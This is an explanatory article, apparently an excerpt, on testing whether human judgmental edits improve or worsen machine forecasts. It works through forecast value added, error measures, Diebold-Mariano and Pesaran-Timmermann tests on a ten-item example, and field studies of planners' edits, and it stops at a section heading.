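# Testing whether human experts improve or degrade machine forecasts

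## What it means for a human edit to add value

Judgmental adjustment is the practice of changing a forecast after a computer has produced it. For example, software at a supermarket chain predicts next week's ice cream sales, a planner who knows about a street festival raises the figure, and the buyers order from the higher number. Finance departments, central banks and weather services make similar adjustments. People have argued about the practice for decades because an edit based on good information looks the same as one based on a hunch. The planner may have information the software lacked, may be an optimist, or may have read a pattern into noise and then got lucky. Telling these cases apart takes records of past forecasts and some statistics.

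The problem is more pressing now that machine forecasts rival those of skilled people. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) that several AI systems on its benchmark were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). A model at the Czech National Bank had an average error of 0.22 percentage points on quarterly GDP, against 0.21 for the bank's economists, according to EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026).

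### From the machine's number to the outcome

*Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) describes how companies usually forecast. A computer system produces a first statistical forecast. Demand planners, who estimate how much of each product a firm will need, then review it and change it if they see fit. Once the outcome is known, everyone can see how far off the forecast was.

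Because the planner sees the machine's number first, the final forecast blends that number with the planner's own view, and there is no record of what the planner would have predicted without seeing the machine's number.

The good reason to change a machine forecast is that the expert has information the model lacks. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Judgment in Forecasting*, call human judgment a "double-edged sword": people can spot a break with the past because they know things the model's set-up leaves out, which is most valuable when conditions change abruptly and the model's fixed parameters become outdated. There are more bad reasons. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, report that people see systematic movement in random series, invent stories to explain it, and give recent events too much weight. Some edit to feel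 that the forecast is theirs, or to justify their role. Office politics and optimism also make forecasts worse.

An edit based on true and relevant knowledge adds no value if the machine's forecast already reflects that knowledge. This is double counting, one of the items in the survey. Suppose a planner knows that sales rise every December and raises the December forecast accordingly. But the software has years of December sales in its data and has already raised the forecast, so the edit counts the same rise twice.

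### Notation and scoring

The machine forecast, m, is the number a statistical model or AI system produces before any person changes it. The edit, a, is the amount the person adds to that number, so the edited forecast is h = m + a. If the person leaves the number alone, a = 0. Once the outcome y is known, the machine error is e = y − m, which is positive when the machine forecast was too low.

These definitions put the edit, a, and the machine's error, e, on the same scale. A perfect edit would equal e, which is known only in hindsight. The error that remains after a real edit is y − h, which equals e − a.

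Measuring the value of an edit requires a record of the machine forecast, m. Many planning systems overwrite the old number with the new one, so nobody can recover the edit. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for forecasting pharmaceutical sales, avoids this problem by preserving the baseline, machine, adjusted and published forecasts.

The squared error of a forecast is the gap between forecast and outcome, multiplied by itself. If the machine forecasts 100, a person raises that to 106 and the outcome is 110, the squared error falls from 100 to 16. Squaring gives large misses more weight, so one miss of 10 adds as much squared error as twenty-five misses of 2. The mean squared error, or MSE, is the average over many forecasts, and lower is better.

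For events that either happen or don't, the forecast is a probability and the outcome is 1 or 0. The mean squared error of these forecasts is called the Brier score (Byun and Wilder, 2026, *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*). Suppose a machine gives an event a 60% chance and a person raises that to 70%. If the event happens, the edit lowers the squared error from 0.16 to 0.09. If it doesn't, the edit raises the squared error from 0.36 to 0.49. A single event can't show whether 60% was a good forecast, because events with a 60% chance fail to happen two times in five, so forecasts have to be judged by their average error over many events.

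### Three questions that people confuse

When someone asks whether an expert adds value, they may be asking whether the person, working alone, is more accurate than the machine. Testing this requires a forecast that the person made before seeing m, which the usual process doesn't produce. Where researchers have collected such forecasts, the person has tended to be less accurate. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) cites a large literature in which people reliably do worse than even simple statistical models. Experiments in a related paper, *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024), also found people less accurate overall, but more accurate than the best available predictor in particular cases that could be identified in advance.

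A manager with a forecasting budget usually wants to know whether the edited forecast, h, is more accurate than the machine's, m. A firm that keeps its records can check this at any time by comparing the two on the same items. The comparison covers the process as it ran, including how well the expert turned knowledge into a number. Beating the machine is a weaker requirement than complementarity, which *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (2022) defines as a combined system with strictly lower loss than both the human alone and the algorithm alone.

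Finally, one can ask whether the person's forecasts contain information that a good combination could use, regardless of how the person used it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines this precisely as the marginal value of information, which is the lowest expected loss achievable with one signal minus the lowest achievable with both. It is never negative, because whoever combines the signals can ignore the second. The paper is about people who receive advice from an AI system. For edits, the roles swap, so the machine forecast is the first signal and the human contribution is the second.

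The word "lowest" matters in that definition. Suppose a machine's forecasts are always 5 units too low, and an editor adds 5 to each one. The edited forecasts are better than the machine's. But anyone could have made the same correction without expert knowledge, so the marginal value of the editor's information is zero.

If an expert's own forecast beats the best forecast that anyone could build from the machine forecast m, the expert must have useful information that m lacks, because a combination of the two could simply adopt the expert's forecast. The same is true if an edited forecast beats that benchmark. If either forecast loses, the expert may know nothing extra, or may know something and use it badly.

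### An expert who loses and still knows something

Alur and colleagues illustrate this with a small model, Y = X + U + ε₁, where Y is the outcome, X is everything in the machine's data, U is something only the expert can observe, and ε₁ is noise that nobody can predict. In their simulation, X is uniformly distributed between −2 and 2, U between −1 and 1, and ε₁ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Since U averages zero and the machine has only X, its best forecast is X.

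The expert sees both X and U but registers only whether each is positive (+1) or negative (−1), and adds random noise, ε₂, as large as the noise in the outcome. The expert's forecast is therefore sign(X) + sign(U) + ε₂. Over 100 simulated samples of 1,000 cases each, Alur and colleagues found a mean squared error of 1.33 for the machine and 2.67 for the expert. They also applied the best possible straight-line correction, in case the expert's forecasts were merely on the wrong scale, but the expert's error was still 1.92.

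The expert clearly loses the contest. Suppose the same expert now edits the machine's forecast, accepting its X and adding only the crude reading of U, so that a = sign(U) + ε₂. The machine alone misses by U + ε₁, and its mean squared error is the sum of the two variances, 1/3 + 1 = 1.33. The edited forecast misses by (U − sign(U)) + ε₁ − ε₂, and its mean squared error is 1/3 + 1 + 1 = 2.33, so the edit makes the forecast a good deal worse.

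The edit still contains sign(U), which the machine cannot get. Keeping only a quarter of each edit, the weight that minimizes error in this model, reduces the mean squared error to 1.21, below the machine's 1.33. So the expert's full edits make the forecast worse than the machine's, even though they contain information that a sensible combination could use.

By contrast, a second expert in the same paper ignores U and forecasts sign(X) + ε₂. This expert's edit is only noise, a = ε₂. The remaining figures follow from the model's assumptions by the same arithmetic.

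| Mean squared error | Expert who sees U | Expert who does not |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Expert alone | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| Machine plus the whole edit | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| Machine plus a quarter of the edit | 1.21 | 1.40 |

The first three rows are identical, partly because of the chosen numbers, since rounding U to plus or minus 1 happens to add exactly as much error, on average, as ignoring U altogether. Still, a firm that employed both experts and kept perfect records of accuracy before and after editing could not tell from those records which expert was worth listening to.

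Amin and colleagues describe in general terms what went wrong for the expert who sees U. They split the effect of a second signal into the value of its information and a behavioural penalty for using it imperfectly. In the example, the information is worth at least 0.125, which is what the quarter-edit rule gains over the machine. Using the whole edit instead raises the error to 1.00 above the machine's, so the penalty is at least 1.125. They study correlation neglect, where a person treats the AI system's recommendation as independent of their own information although both draw on shared evidence. The planner's December problem is an example of this mistake. Penalties of some kind seem to be common. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) notes that extra human information always creates the potential for a better joint result, but cites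 several studies in which people working with an AI system did worse than the system alone.

Even when a human forecast contains useful information, someone has to know how to weight it against the machine's. Byun and Wilder prove that if the decision maker knows how both signals relate to the truth, any signal that isn't completely redundant can lower the squared error. Without that knowledge, the result is considerably weaker. In their model, a person unsure of the AI signal's quality can still guarantee an improvement if the signal tracks the truth at least a little and its errors don't tend to coincide with the person's own. If the errors do coincide, a guarantee requires a better AI signal, a noisier human one, or both. Their model adds an AI signal to a human's judgment, but the same problem arises when an untested human edits a machine forecast.

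Experts like the one in the model exist in practice. Alur and colleagues studied 3,617 patients who came to emergency rooms with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. They compared physicians' decisions to admit or discharge with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard risk measure based on nine patient characteristics. A decision counted as correct if the physician admitted a patient who later needed urgent treatment, died within 30 days or returned to hospital, or discharged a patient who did none of these. Physicians were right 55% of the time. A rule that admits everyone with a score above 2 was right 66% of the time and still caught 97% of the patients who needed care, compared with the physicians' 99%. The comparison is slightly unfair to the physicians, who admitted 86% of patients, presumably because a needless night in hospital is a smaller mistake than a missed bleed. Despite their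 lower accuracy, there was strong evidence that physicians could distinguish between patients with the same nine characteristics. Among other things, the score omits whether a patient takes blood thinners, which a physician can find out by asking.

### Ten forecasts to test

The tests in the following sections all use the same small, fictional dataset, so that readers can check every step by hand. In it, one expert works at a firm that sells ten products. For each product, the machine forecasts sales of 100 units, the expert sees that forecast and changes it, and the firm learns the actual sales at the end of the month.

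| Item | Machine forecast m | Edit a | Edited forecast h = m + a | Outcome y | Machine error e = y − m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | +25 | 125 | 110 | +10 |
| 2 | 100 | +15 | 115 | 108 | +8 |
| 3 | 100 | −20 | 80 | 94 | −6 |
| 4 | 100 | +10 | 110 | 104 | +4 |
| 5 | 100 | −20 | 80 | 88 | −12 |
| 6 | 100 | −10 | 90 | 102 | +2 |
| 7 | 100 | +10 | 110 | 96 | −4 |
| 8 | 100 | +25 | 125 | 114 | +14 |
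| 9 | 100 | −10 | 90 | 92 | −8 |
| 10 | 100 | −15 | 85 | 94 | −6 |

For item 3, the machine forecast 100, the expert lowered it by 20, to 80, and the firm sold 94, so the machine's forecast was 6 too high. Columns m, a and h are available on the day of the forecast, but y and e are available only at the end of the month, so the expert can't see the error while editing.

The machine errors add up to +2 over the ten items, an average of 0.2 units. Adding a constant to every machine forecast would therefore improve accuracy by almost nothing, so an editor can't add much value here just by correcting a consistent tendency to forecast too low. As in most firms, there is no record of what the expert would have forecast without seeing the machine's number, so these data can't show whether the expert alone would be more accurate than the machine alone.

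## Comparing errors before and after the edit

The most direct way to judge an edit is to measure the error before and after it. Business forecasters call the difference forecast value added, or FVA. *FVA* (Gilliland, 2013) defines it as the change in a performance metric that a firm can attribute to one step or participant in its forecasting process. Gilliland, then a marketing manager for forecasting software at SAS, has long promoted the method.

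An analyst needs three numbers for each item and period: the machine forecast, the final forecast and the outcome. A firm that has forecast 100 items every week for a year has 5,200 such records. Analysts usually add a naive forecast, which just repeats the last observed value, as a baseline, because a forecasting system that can't beat it isn't worth paying for.

The analyst then averages the error at each step and subtracts it from the previous step's average. In Gilliland's illustration, the naive forecast has a mean absolute percentage error (MAPE, the average miss as a percentage of the outcome) of 50%, the statistical forecast 40%, and the forecast after management's changes 42%. The software reduced the error by 10 percentage points and the managers' changes raised it by 2, neither of which can be seen from the final 42% alone.

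The ten-item example has no earlier sales, so there is no naive forecast to start from, but the analyst can still compare the machine with the expert:

| Error measure | Machine forecast | Edited forecast | FVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 7.4 units | 9.8 units | −2.4 units |
| MAPE | 7.4% | 9.8% | −2.4 points |
| Mean squared error | 67.6 | 111.6 | −44.0 |

The expert improved four forecasts (items 2, 5, 8 and 9) and made the other six worse. All three measures agree, partly because every product here sells about 100 units.

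### Which error to average

With a less uniform set of products, whether the edits appear to help can depend on the error measure. Suppose the machine's forecasts for two products are each off by 6 units, and the edited forecasts are off by 1 and 9. The average absolute error falls from 6 to 5, but the average squared error rises from 36 to 41. Which measure matters depends on whether one large miss costs the firm more than several small ones.

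Percentage errors can mislead when outcomes are small. Say a planner raises one forecast from 1,000 to 1,100 and the firm sells exactly 1,100, then raises another from 4 to 6 and the firm sells 2. The edits cut the total miss from 102 units to 4, but the second product's percentage error rises from 100% to 200%, and the MAPE over both products from 55% to 100%. Percentage errors are also larger when a forecast is too high than when it is too low by the same amount. A forecast of 100 that misses by 50 has an error of 100% if sales were 50, but only 33% if they were 150, so a planner can improve the MAPE by lowering uncertain forecasts.

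Averaging errors in units has the opposite fault, because the biggest sellers dominate the average. If editing raises the error on one very large product from 500 to 600 units and halves the error on each of nine small ones from 20 to 10, the mean absolute error rises from 68 to 69.

*Measuring the Accuracy of Judgmental Adjustments to SKU-level Demand Forecasts*, a working paper on edits to forecasts for individual products, found these standard measures generally unsuitable for this comparison. It also criticizes the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE, which many forecasters use to avoid the problems of percentages. MASE divides the error on each product by the error of a benchmark and averages the ratios, which favors the benchmark. Suppose the machine forecast is the benchmark, and editing halves the error on one product and doubles it on another. The ratios are 0.5 and 2, and their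 average is 1.25, so editing appears to have made the forecasts 25% worse. If the edited forecast is the benchmark instead, the ratios are 2 and 0.5, and the machine forecast appears 25% worse.

*Measuring forecasting accuracy* (Davydenko and Fildes, 2013) recommends a relative measure that removes this advantage. The analyst divides each product's mean absolute error after editing by its mean absolute error before editing, then takes the geometric mean of these ratios, weighting each product by its number of forecasts. Ratios of 0.5 and 2 have a geometric mean of 1, whichever forecast serves as the benchmark. A result of 0.9 means that editing cut the typical error by 10%. For the one large product and nine small ones, the result is 0.55, a 45% cut.

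This measure needs several forecasts per product, because a single month in which the machine was almost exactly right would give an enormous ratio. It also gives a product that sells ten units a month the same weight as one that sells ten thousand. A firm that earns most of its profit from a few products may prefer to weight the errors, as *Data Science for Supply Chain Forecasting* (Vandeput, 2021) suggests for critical items.

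### Accuracy is not profit

None of these measures is in money, which is Doherty's main complaint in *A Critical Evaluation of the Assumptions of Forecast Value Added* (2024). Doherty is head of communication at Lokad, which sells software for automating supply chain decisions and so has a commercial interest in firms giving up manual edits. Lokad's essay *Show me the money* (2024) gives an example. The automatic forecast is 50 units, the edited forecast is 55 and turns out to be more accurate, but the supplier ships only in boxes of 50. If a second box would cost more than the extra sales would bring in, the firm orders one box either way, so the edit improves accuracy and takes staff time without changing the order.

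Doherty also objects that departments that know their FVA is being watched may change forecasts just to look useful. Doherty adds that when marketing raises a forecast because of a new slogan and sales do rise, marketing gets the credit in the FVA report, even if sales rose for some other reason. Doherty concludes that firms can use FVA once, to show overconfident planners how badly they do, but shouldn't run it permanently.

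The point about money is correct, though Gilliland had already conceded in a 2010 book that a one-point gain might not pay for the analyst who produces it. SAS's *Forecast Value Added Q&A (Part 7)* (2013) suggests converting FVA into dollars if a firm has a reliable figure for the cost of each point of error. The box example is also weaker than it seems, because across thousands of orders some forecasts will be close to the point where five units of extra accuracy change what the firm buys.

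A single edit may improve a forecast by luck, but luck evens out over many edits, so Vandeput advises measuring forecast value added (FVA) over several forecasting cycles. Doherty argues that no amount of data would help, because even a long run of good results wouldn't confirm the reasons people gave for their edits. Data can't confirm those reasons, but it can help a manager who is deciding whether to keep the editing step and mostly wants to know whether the gain will last.

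The practitioners' journal Foresight printed the critique with five replies, by Jeff Baker, Stefan de Kok, Igor Gusakov, Marina Sologubova and Nicolas Vandeput. All five have titles that support FVA, from Baker's *The Gold Standard for Collaborative Forecasting* (2024) to Sologubova's *FVA Remains Relevant and Valuable* (2024). Two issues earlier, though, Baker (2023), in *Enhancements to the Forecast Value Added Framework*, had called FVA simple and powerful but acknowledged weaknesses, and de Kok (2023), in *A Critical Review of Forecast Value Added*, had proposed changes to its formula, its error metric and the way it separates different kinds of error.

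Baker, who runs a supply chain consultancy, defended the method in a January 2025 debate with Joannes Vermorel, chief executive of Lokad, which hosted it. Baker advised editing rarely and only on new information, and making people state their assumptions so that the firm can check them the next month. Baker also cited a survey of eight consumer goods companies, a small sample for a general rule, in which each 1% cut in forecast error was worth $1.7 million per billion dollars of revenue, plus about $1 million from fewer forecasts that were too low. Vermorel replied that firms should build knowledge into the model instead of editing its forecasts. If marketing reports its advertising budget, a forecaster can add that as an input and test it on past data the same day, whereas it takes months to find out whether an edit helps. That works where past data on the input exist. Baker answered that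 some events don't repeat, which leaves nothing to test the model on.

### Could the difference be chance?

The ten edits raised the mean squared error from 67.6 to 111.6. Before blaming the expert, a manager should check how easily chance could have produced this increase over only ten edits. Diebold and Mariano proposed the standard test in 1995. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) describe it as essentially a robust t-statistic, meaning an average divided by an estimate of how much that average varies by chance. *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* stresses that the test was meant for comparing forecasts, and criticises its use for comparing the models behind them. The test therefore suits a comparison of machine and edited forecasts.

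The first step is to compute the loss differential, d, which is the machine's loss on an item minus the edited forecast's loss. A positive d means the edit helped. With squared error, d = e² − (e − a)².

| Item | Machine squared error | Edited squared error | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 225 | −125 |
| 2 | 64 | 49 | +15 |
| 3 | 36 | 196 | −160 |
| 4 | 16 | 36 | −20 |
| 5 | 144 | 64 | +80 |
| 6 | 4 | 144 | −140 |
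| 7 | 16 | 196 | −180 |
| 8 | 196 | 121 | +75 |
| 9 | 64 | 4 | +60 |
| 10 | 36 | 81 | −45 |

The mean of d is −44. The null hypothesis is that the true mean is zero, meaning that the two forecasts are equally accurate in the long run.

Next comes the variance of d. For forecasts made one period ahead, it is the average squared distance of each d from −44, which comes to 9,214, and its square root is about 96. The Diebold-Mariano statistic is the mean divided by this root and multiplied by the square root of the number of forecasts, n:

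√10 × (−44 / 96) = −1.45

In small samples, tests using this statistic reject the null hypothesis too often. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold published two corrections in 1997. The first multiplies the statistic by √[(n + 1 − 2k + k(k − 1)/n) / n], where k is the number of periods ahead being forecast. With n = 10 and k = 1, the factor is √0.9, or about 0.95, and the statistic becomes −1.38. The second compares the result with a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom instead of the normal distribution, because the variance estimate is imprecise when there are few forecasts.

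With nine degrees of freedom, a statistic at least this far from zero in either direction occurs about 20% of the time when the two forecasts are equally accurate. Rejecting equal accuracy at the usual 5% level would require a statistic above 2.26 or below −2.26. The test also works with other losses, such as absolute errors, which give a statistic of −1.30 and a probability of about 23%. So the data don't show that the expert is worse than the machine, even though the expert's mean squared error is 65% higher. If the same average and spread had held over 22 forecasts, the test would have rejected equal accuracy.

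This calculation also treats the ten products as ten independent trials. If a heatwave raised sales of all ten in the same month, they would provide less evidence than ten independent trials would.

### Forecasts made several periods ahead

The variance is harder to estimate when forecasts are made further ahead. Surprises from March to July affect the errors of both a forecast made in January for July and one made in February for August. These errors tend to move together, so consecutive values of d do too. The test therefore uses the long-run variance, which is the ordinary variance of d plus twice its covariance with each of the k − 1 values before it.

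Each covariance is an estimate. With eight forecasts made six periods ahead, the covariance between values five periods apart is based on only three pairs. The sum, which estimates a variance, can come out negative, and then the statistic can't be computed because it requires the sum's square root.

Diebold and Mariano expected negative estimates of the long-run variance to be rare. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, checked this with 10,000 simulated samples per setting. For forecasts six periods ahead, the estimate was negative in about 42% of samples with 8 forecasts, 22% with 16, 9% with 32 and 2% with 64. These figures are for errors with no correlation over time, and strong correlation lowered them somewhat. Several published studies had used the Diebold-Mariano test on fewer than 25 forecasts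 at horizons of six periods or more.

Diebold and Mariano suggested treating a negative variance estimate as zero, which amounts to rejecting equal accuracy automatically. In simulations where the forecasts were equally accurate and the test should have rejected 10% of the time, this rule rejected 47% of the time with eight forecasts made six periods ahead.

Harvey and colleagues recommend a method by Coroneo and Iacone for such cases. It estimates the variance from the slowest cycles in the series of d values by averaging squared quantities, so the estimate can't be negative. It then compares the statistic with a t distribution that has twice as many degrees of freedom as the number of cycles. In the same eight-forecast setting, it wrongly rejected about 8% of the time. However, it is less likely to detect a real difference. For eight forecasts one period ahead, the ordinary corrected test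 detected one in 71% of simulations, while the new method did so in 56% or 36%, depending on how many cycles it used. Harvey and colleagues therefore keep the ordinary test for forecasts one period ahead.

### Why equal accuracy leaves the question open

As with the two simulated experts, even unlimited data on accuracy would not show whether this expert knew something, because the loss differential simplifies to d = 2ae − a². The first term is positive when the edit goes in the direction of the machine's error. The second term lowers d for any edit, by the square of the edit's size.

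Over the ten items, a × e averages 123 and a² averages 290, so the mean of d is 2 × 123 − 290 = −44. An expert whose edits had the same sizes but no relation to the machine's errors would on average have scored about −290. This expert did far better because the edits tended to go up where the machine was too low and down where it was too high. The Diebold-Mariano test compares −44 with zero, the score of an expert who leaves every forecast alone, not with −290.

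## Right direction, wrong size

An expert can be right that a machine forecast is too low and still make it worse by raising it too much. In the formula from the last section, d = 2ae − a², the first term grows in proportion to the edit but the second grows with its square, so a large enough edit makes d negative, even when the expert has a good reason for it.

### The zero-to-two rule

An edit reduces the error of a single forecast when d is positive, which means a² < 2ae. Dividing both sides by e² gives (a/e)² < 2(a/e), which holds only when a/e is between 0 and 2. The edit must therefore go in the direction of the machine's error and be less than twice its size. At exactly 2, the edited forecast is off by as much as the machine's, in the opposite direction. If the machine was exactly right, e is 0 and any edit increases the error.

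Put another way, an edit helps if the outcome falls on the expert's side of the halfway point between the machine forecast and the edited one. For item 1, the expert raised the forecast from 100 to 125, so the halfway point is 112.5. Sales came to 110, so the machine was closer, even though the expert was right to expect more than 100.

Petropoulos, Fildes and Goodwin, in *Do ‘big losses’ in judgmental adjustments to statistical forecasts affect experts’ behaviour?*, classify edits by this ratio, a/e. The error left after an edit is |1 − a/e| times the machine's error. A ratio of 0.5 removes half the error, a ratio of 1 removes all of it, and a ratio of 1.5 overshoots, leaving an error half as large in the opposite direction. The paper defines a "big loss" as a ratio below −1 or above 3, where the edit more than doubles the error.

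| Item | Edit a | Machine error e | a/e | Remaining error, as a multiple of the machine's | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +25 | +10 | 2.50 | 1.50 | worse |
| 2 | +15 | +8 | 1.88 | 0.88 | better |
| 3 | −20 | −6 | 3.33 | 2.33 | big loss |
| 4 | +10 | +4 | 2.50 | 1.50 | worse |
| 5 | −20 | −12 | 1.67 | 0.67 | better |
| 6 | −10 | +2 | −5.00 | 6.00 | big loss |
| 7 | +10 | −4 | −2.50 | 3.50 | big loss |
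| 8 | +25 | +14 | 1.79 | 0.79 | better |
| 9 | −10 | −8 | 1.25 | 0.25 | better |
| 10 | −15 | −6 | 2.50 | 1.50 | worse |

The expert moved eight of the ten forecasts in the right direction, but only four of those edits helped. All eight were larger than the machine's error, and the edits to items 1, 3, 4 and 10 overshot by too much to improve the forecasts. If every edit had been half as large, all eight would have helped.

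The ratio is a poor guide to the quality of any single judgement, because it depends heavily on how close the machine's forecast was. The expert cut the forecasts for items 6 and 9 by 10 units each, yet item 9 ranks as the best edit in the table and item 6 as the worst.

### Could the directions be luck?

Eight out of ten sounds like skill. Pesaran and Timmermann (1992), in *A Simple Nonparametric Test of Predictive Performance*, devised the usual test for this. They had in mind forecasts of whether a variable will rise or fall, and applied the test to surveys in which manufacturers reported expected and actual price changes. For edits, the forecast is the sign of a, and the outcome is the sign of e. The ten items give this table:

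| | Outcome above machine forecast | Outcome below machine forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Expert raised the forecast | 4 | 1 |
| Expert cut the forecast | 1 | 4 |

The observed hit rate, P, is 8/10 = 0.8. The analyst compares it with P*, the hit rate to expect if the expert's directions had nothing to do with the outcomes. Let p be the share of edits that go up and q the share of outcomes above the machine forecast. Then:

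P* = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Here p and q are both 0.5, so P* is 0.5.

Next the analyst needs to know how much the gap between P and P* would vary by chance. The variance of the hit rate is P*(1 − P*)/n, or 0.025. But P* is an estimate too, because another sample would have slightly different values of p and q. Its variance is:

[(2q − 1)²p(1 − p) + (2p − 1)²q(1 − q)]/n + 4pq(1 − p)(1 − q)/n²

When p and q are both 0.5, the first part disappears and the second is 0.0025. This variation affects P and P* alike, so it cancels out of the gap, and the analyst subtracts it. The test statistic is the gap divided by the square root of what is left:

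(0.8 − 0.5) / √(0.025 − 0.0025) = 2.0

If the expert were guessing, the statistic would roughly follow a standard normal distribution, and a value of 2.0 or more would occur about 2% of the time. The Python library statsmodels leaves out the term with n², which matters only in small samples. Without that term, the statistic is 1.90 and the probability is about 3%.

Either figure would pass the usual 5% threshold, but both rely on a large-sample approximation, and there are only ten forecasts. Fisher's exact test counts the possible choices instead. The expert raised five forecasts and cut five, and there are 252 ways to choose which five of the ten to raise. Of these, 25 get eight directions right and one gets all ten right, so someone choosing five at random would do at least as well as this expert in 26 of 252 cases, or about 10% of the time.

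So ten cases can't rule out luck. With 20 cases, split evenly in the same way, and the same 80% hit rate, the exact probability of getting such a result by luck would fall to about 1%.

### The expert who always cuts

A person can adjust forecasts in the right direction by chance or through a habit of adjusting them one way. Suppose a machine's forecasts are too high in 80 cases out of 100. A person who cuts every forecast moves 80 of them in the right direction without knowing anything about individual cases. If an analyst compared this record with coin flips, it would look like overwhelming evidence of skill, since a fair coin gives 80 or more heads in 100 tosses less than once in a billion attempts. Small cuts might even improve accuracy, but the software could do the same by subtracting a fixed amount.

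The Pesaran-Timmermann test accounts for this through P*, the expected hit rate. For the person who always cuts, p is 0 and q is 0.2, so P* is 0.8, the same as the observed hit rate. The variance is also zero, so the statistic is undefined. This is sensible, because someone who always adjusts in the same direction provides no evidence about whether they can tell when a forecast should be raised and when it should be cut.

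Now suppose a second person edits the same 100 forecasts, raising 30 and cutting 70. This person raises 14 of the 20 forecasts that were too low and cuts 64 of the 80 that were too high. That makes 78 edits in the right direction, two fewer than the person who always cuts. But someone who raised 30 forecasts and cut 70 at random would get only 62 right on average, and the test statistic is about 4.4. The second person has a lower hit rate but clearly has some ability to tell which forecasts are too low and which are too high.

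The problem had come up in finance a decade earlier. Henriksson and Merton (1981), in *On Market Timing and Investment Performance Part II*, proposed a test for investors who predict whether stocks will do better than bonds. Stocks usually do, so an investor who always predicts it will have a good record. The test adds two numbers: the share of periods the investor called correctly when stocks did better, and the same share when bonds did better. A sum of 1 means the forecasts are worthless. Always predicting stocks scores 1 + 0 = 1, and the person who always cuts also scores 1. The second editor scores 0.7 + 0.8 = 1.5, and the expert with ten items scores 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6.

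Henriksson and Merton's test of whether a sum is far enough above 1 uses the same probabilities as Fisher's exact test, so it also gives 10% for the ten items. They noted that a sum well below 1 is informative too, because doing the opposite of what an always-wrong investor does is as useful as copying one who is always right. But they thought that anyone clever enough to be reliably wrong would probably notice, so they preferred to test only for sums above 1.

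### How planners' edits turned out

The best-known evidence on real edits comes from four British-based companies: a retailer, a food company, a pharmaceutical company and a maker of cleaning products. For *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) collected more than 60,000 of the companies' forecasts, sat in on review meetings and interviewed the forecasters. The pharmaceutical company held 17 of these meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of managers' time.

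Fildes and Goodwin report that the companies changed 75% of their forecasts on average, but the share across all the forecasts in the study was much lower. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier account, lists 66,068 forecasts, of which planners changed only 19%. Most of the records came from the retailer, which had thousands of products to forecast each week and left nearly all of the forecasts unchanged. The three manufacturers changed between 61% and 92%.

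The 2006 paper also sorts the edits by direction and size. The error columns show percentage errors before and after editing, and the means exclude the most extreme cases.

| Edits | Right way, too small | Right way, too large | Wrong way | Mean error | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 33.6% | 32.0% | 34.4% | 29.1 → 39.6 | 20.2 → 17.6 |
| Manufacturers, cut | 46.5% | 25.2% | 28.3% | 46.9 → 26.6 | 20.7 → 15.7 |
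| Retailer, raised | 17.0% | 32.4% | 50.6% | 32.1 → 64.9 | 21.2 → 43.2 |
| Retailer, cut | 46.3% | 33.2% | 20.5% | 40.9 → 28.5 | 25.0 → 20.9 |

The first row shows the same pattern as the ten-item example, on a larger scale. When manufacturers raised a forecast, they had the direction right about two-thirds of the time, and the median error fell. The mean error still rose by more than ten points, because some of the increases were far too large or went the wrong way. Cuts did much better. Part of this difference comes from the bias of percentage errors against high forecasts, but that bias can't explain why increases also went the wrong way more often than cuts. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, often encouraged by colleagues in sales and marketing.

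Planners chose the right direction more often than chance. In the manufacturers' edited cases, the outcome was above the machine forecast about 49% of the time and planners raised 54% of forecasts, so choosing directions at random in the same proportions would have been right half the time. The planners were right 68% of the time. At the retailer, the machine forecast was too high in 63% of edited cases. Random choices would have been right 48% of the time, and the planners were right 63% of the time. With thousands of edits, gaps this large aren't luck.

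Adjusting a forecast in the right direction may not reflect any special market knowledge, however. At the retailer, repeating the last sales figure was more accurate than the software's forecast, so a planner could have picked many directions correctly just by looking at recent sales.

Larger edits were also more likely to go in the right direction. Among the manufacturers' increases, the smaller half went the right way 55% of the time and the larger half 74%. For cuts, the figures were 63% and 79%. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that large edits take courage, so people make them only when they have a good reason, while many small edits are tweaks made to show that the forecaster is doing the job. The journal version of the study, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), concludes that edits improved accuracy on average in three of the four companies,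 but that smaller ones often reduced it.

The 2006 paper tested whether firms should ban small edits by cancelling the smallest half of the edits in data it had set aside for testing. The mean error rose in three of the four groups in the table above and barely changed in the fourth. Most of the damage came from large mistakes. Many small edits go in the right direction but not far enough, and under the zero-to-two rule those always help a little.

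Fildes and Goodwin make a stronger claim for banning increases. They write that edits at the three manufacturers reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points, and that the reduction would have been over 20 points if planners had been allowed only to cut forecasts. The 2006 figures support the 3.6, but the 20 points is the improvement on only the forecasts that planners cut. Averaged over all the edited forecasts, as the 3.6 is, the gain from cuts alone is about 9 points. That is still a large improvement, and the only drawback of a ban would be losing the increases planners make for promotions that the software doesn't account for.

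The comparison that makes the retailer's increases look terrible is unfair. Its forecasters were often trying to estimate a level of demand that sales would rarely exceed, so that shops wouldn't run out. Given a statistical forecast of 500, they might enter 550 because that was a safe amount to stock. They called the result a forecast, and nobody had written down that it meant something else. Tests of direction and size don't work if the person and the machine are predicting different things.

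These companies' records are about twenty years old, and researchers published a larger reanalysis of such edits in 2025.

### Big losses

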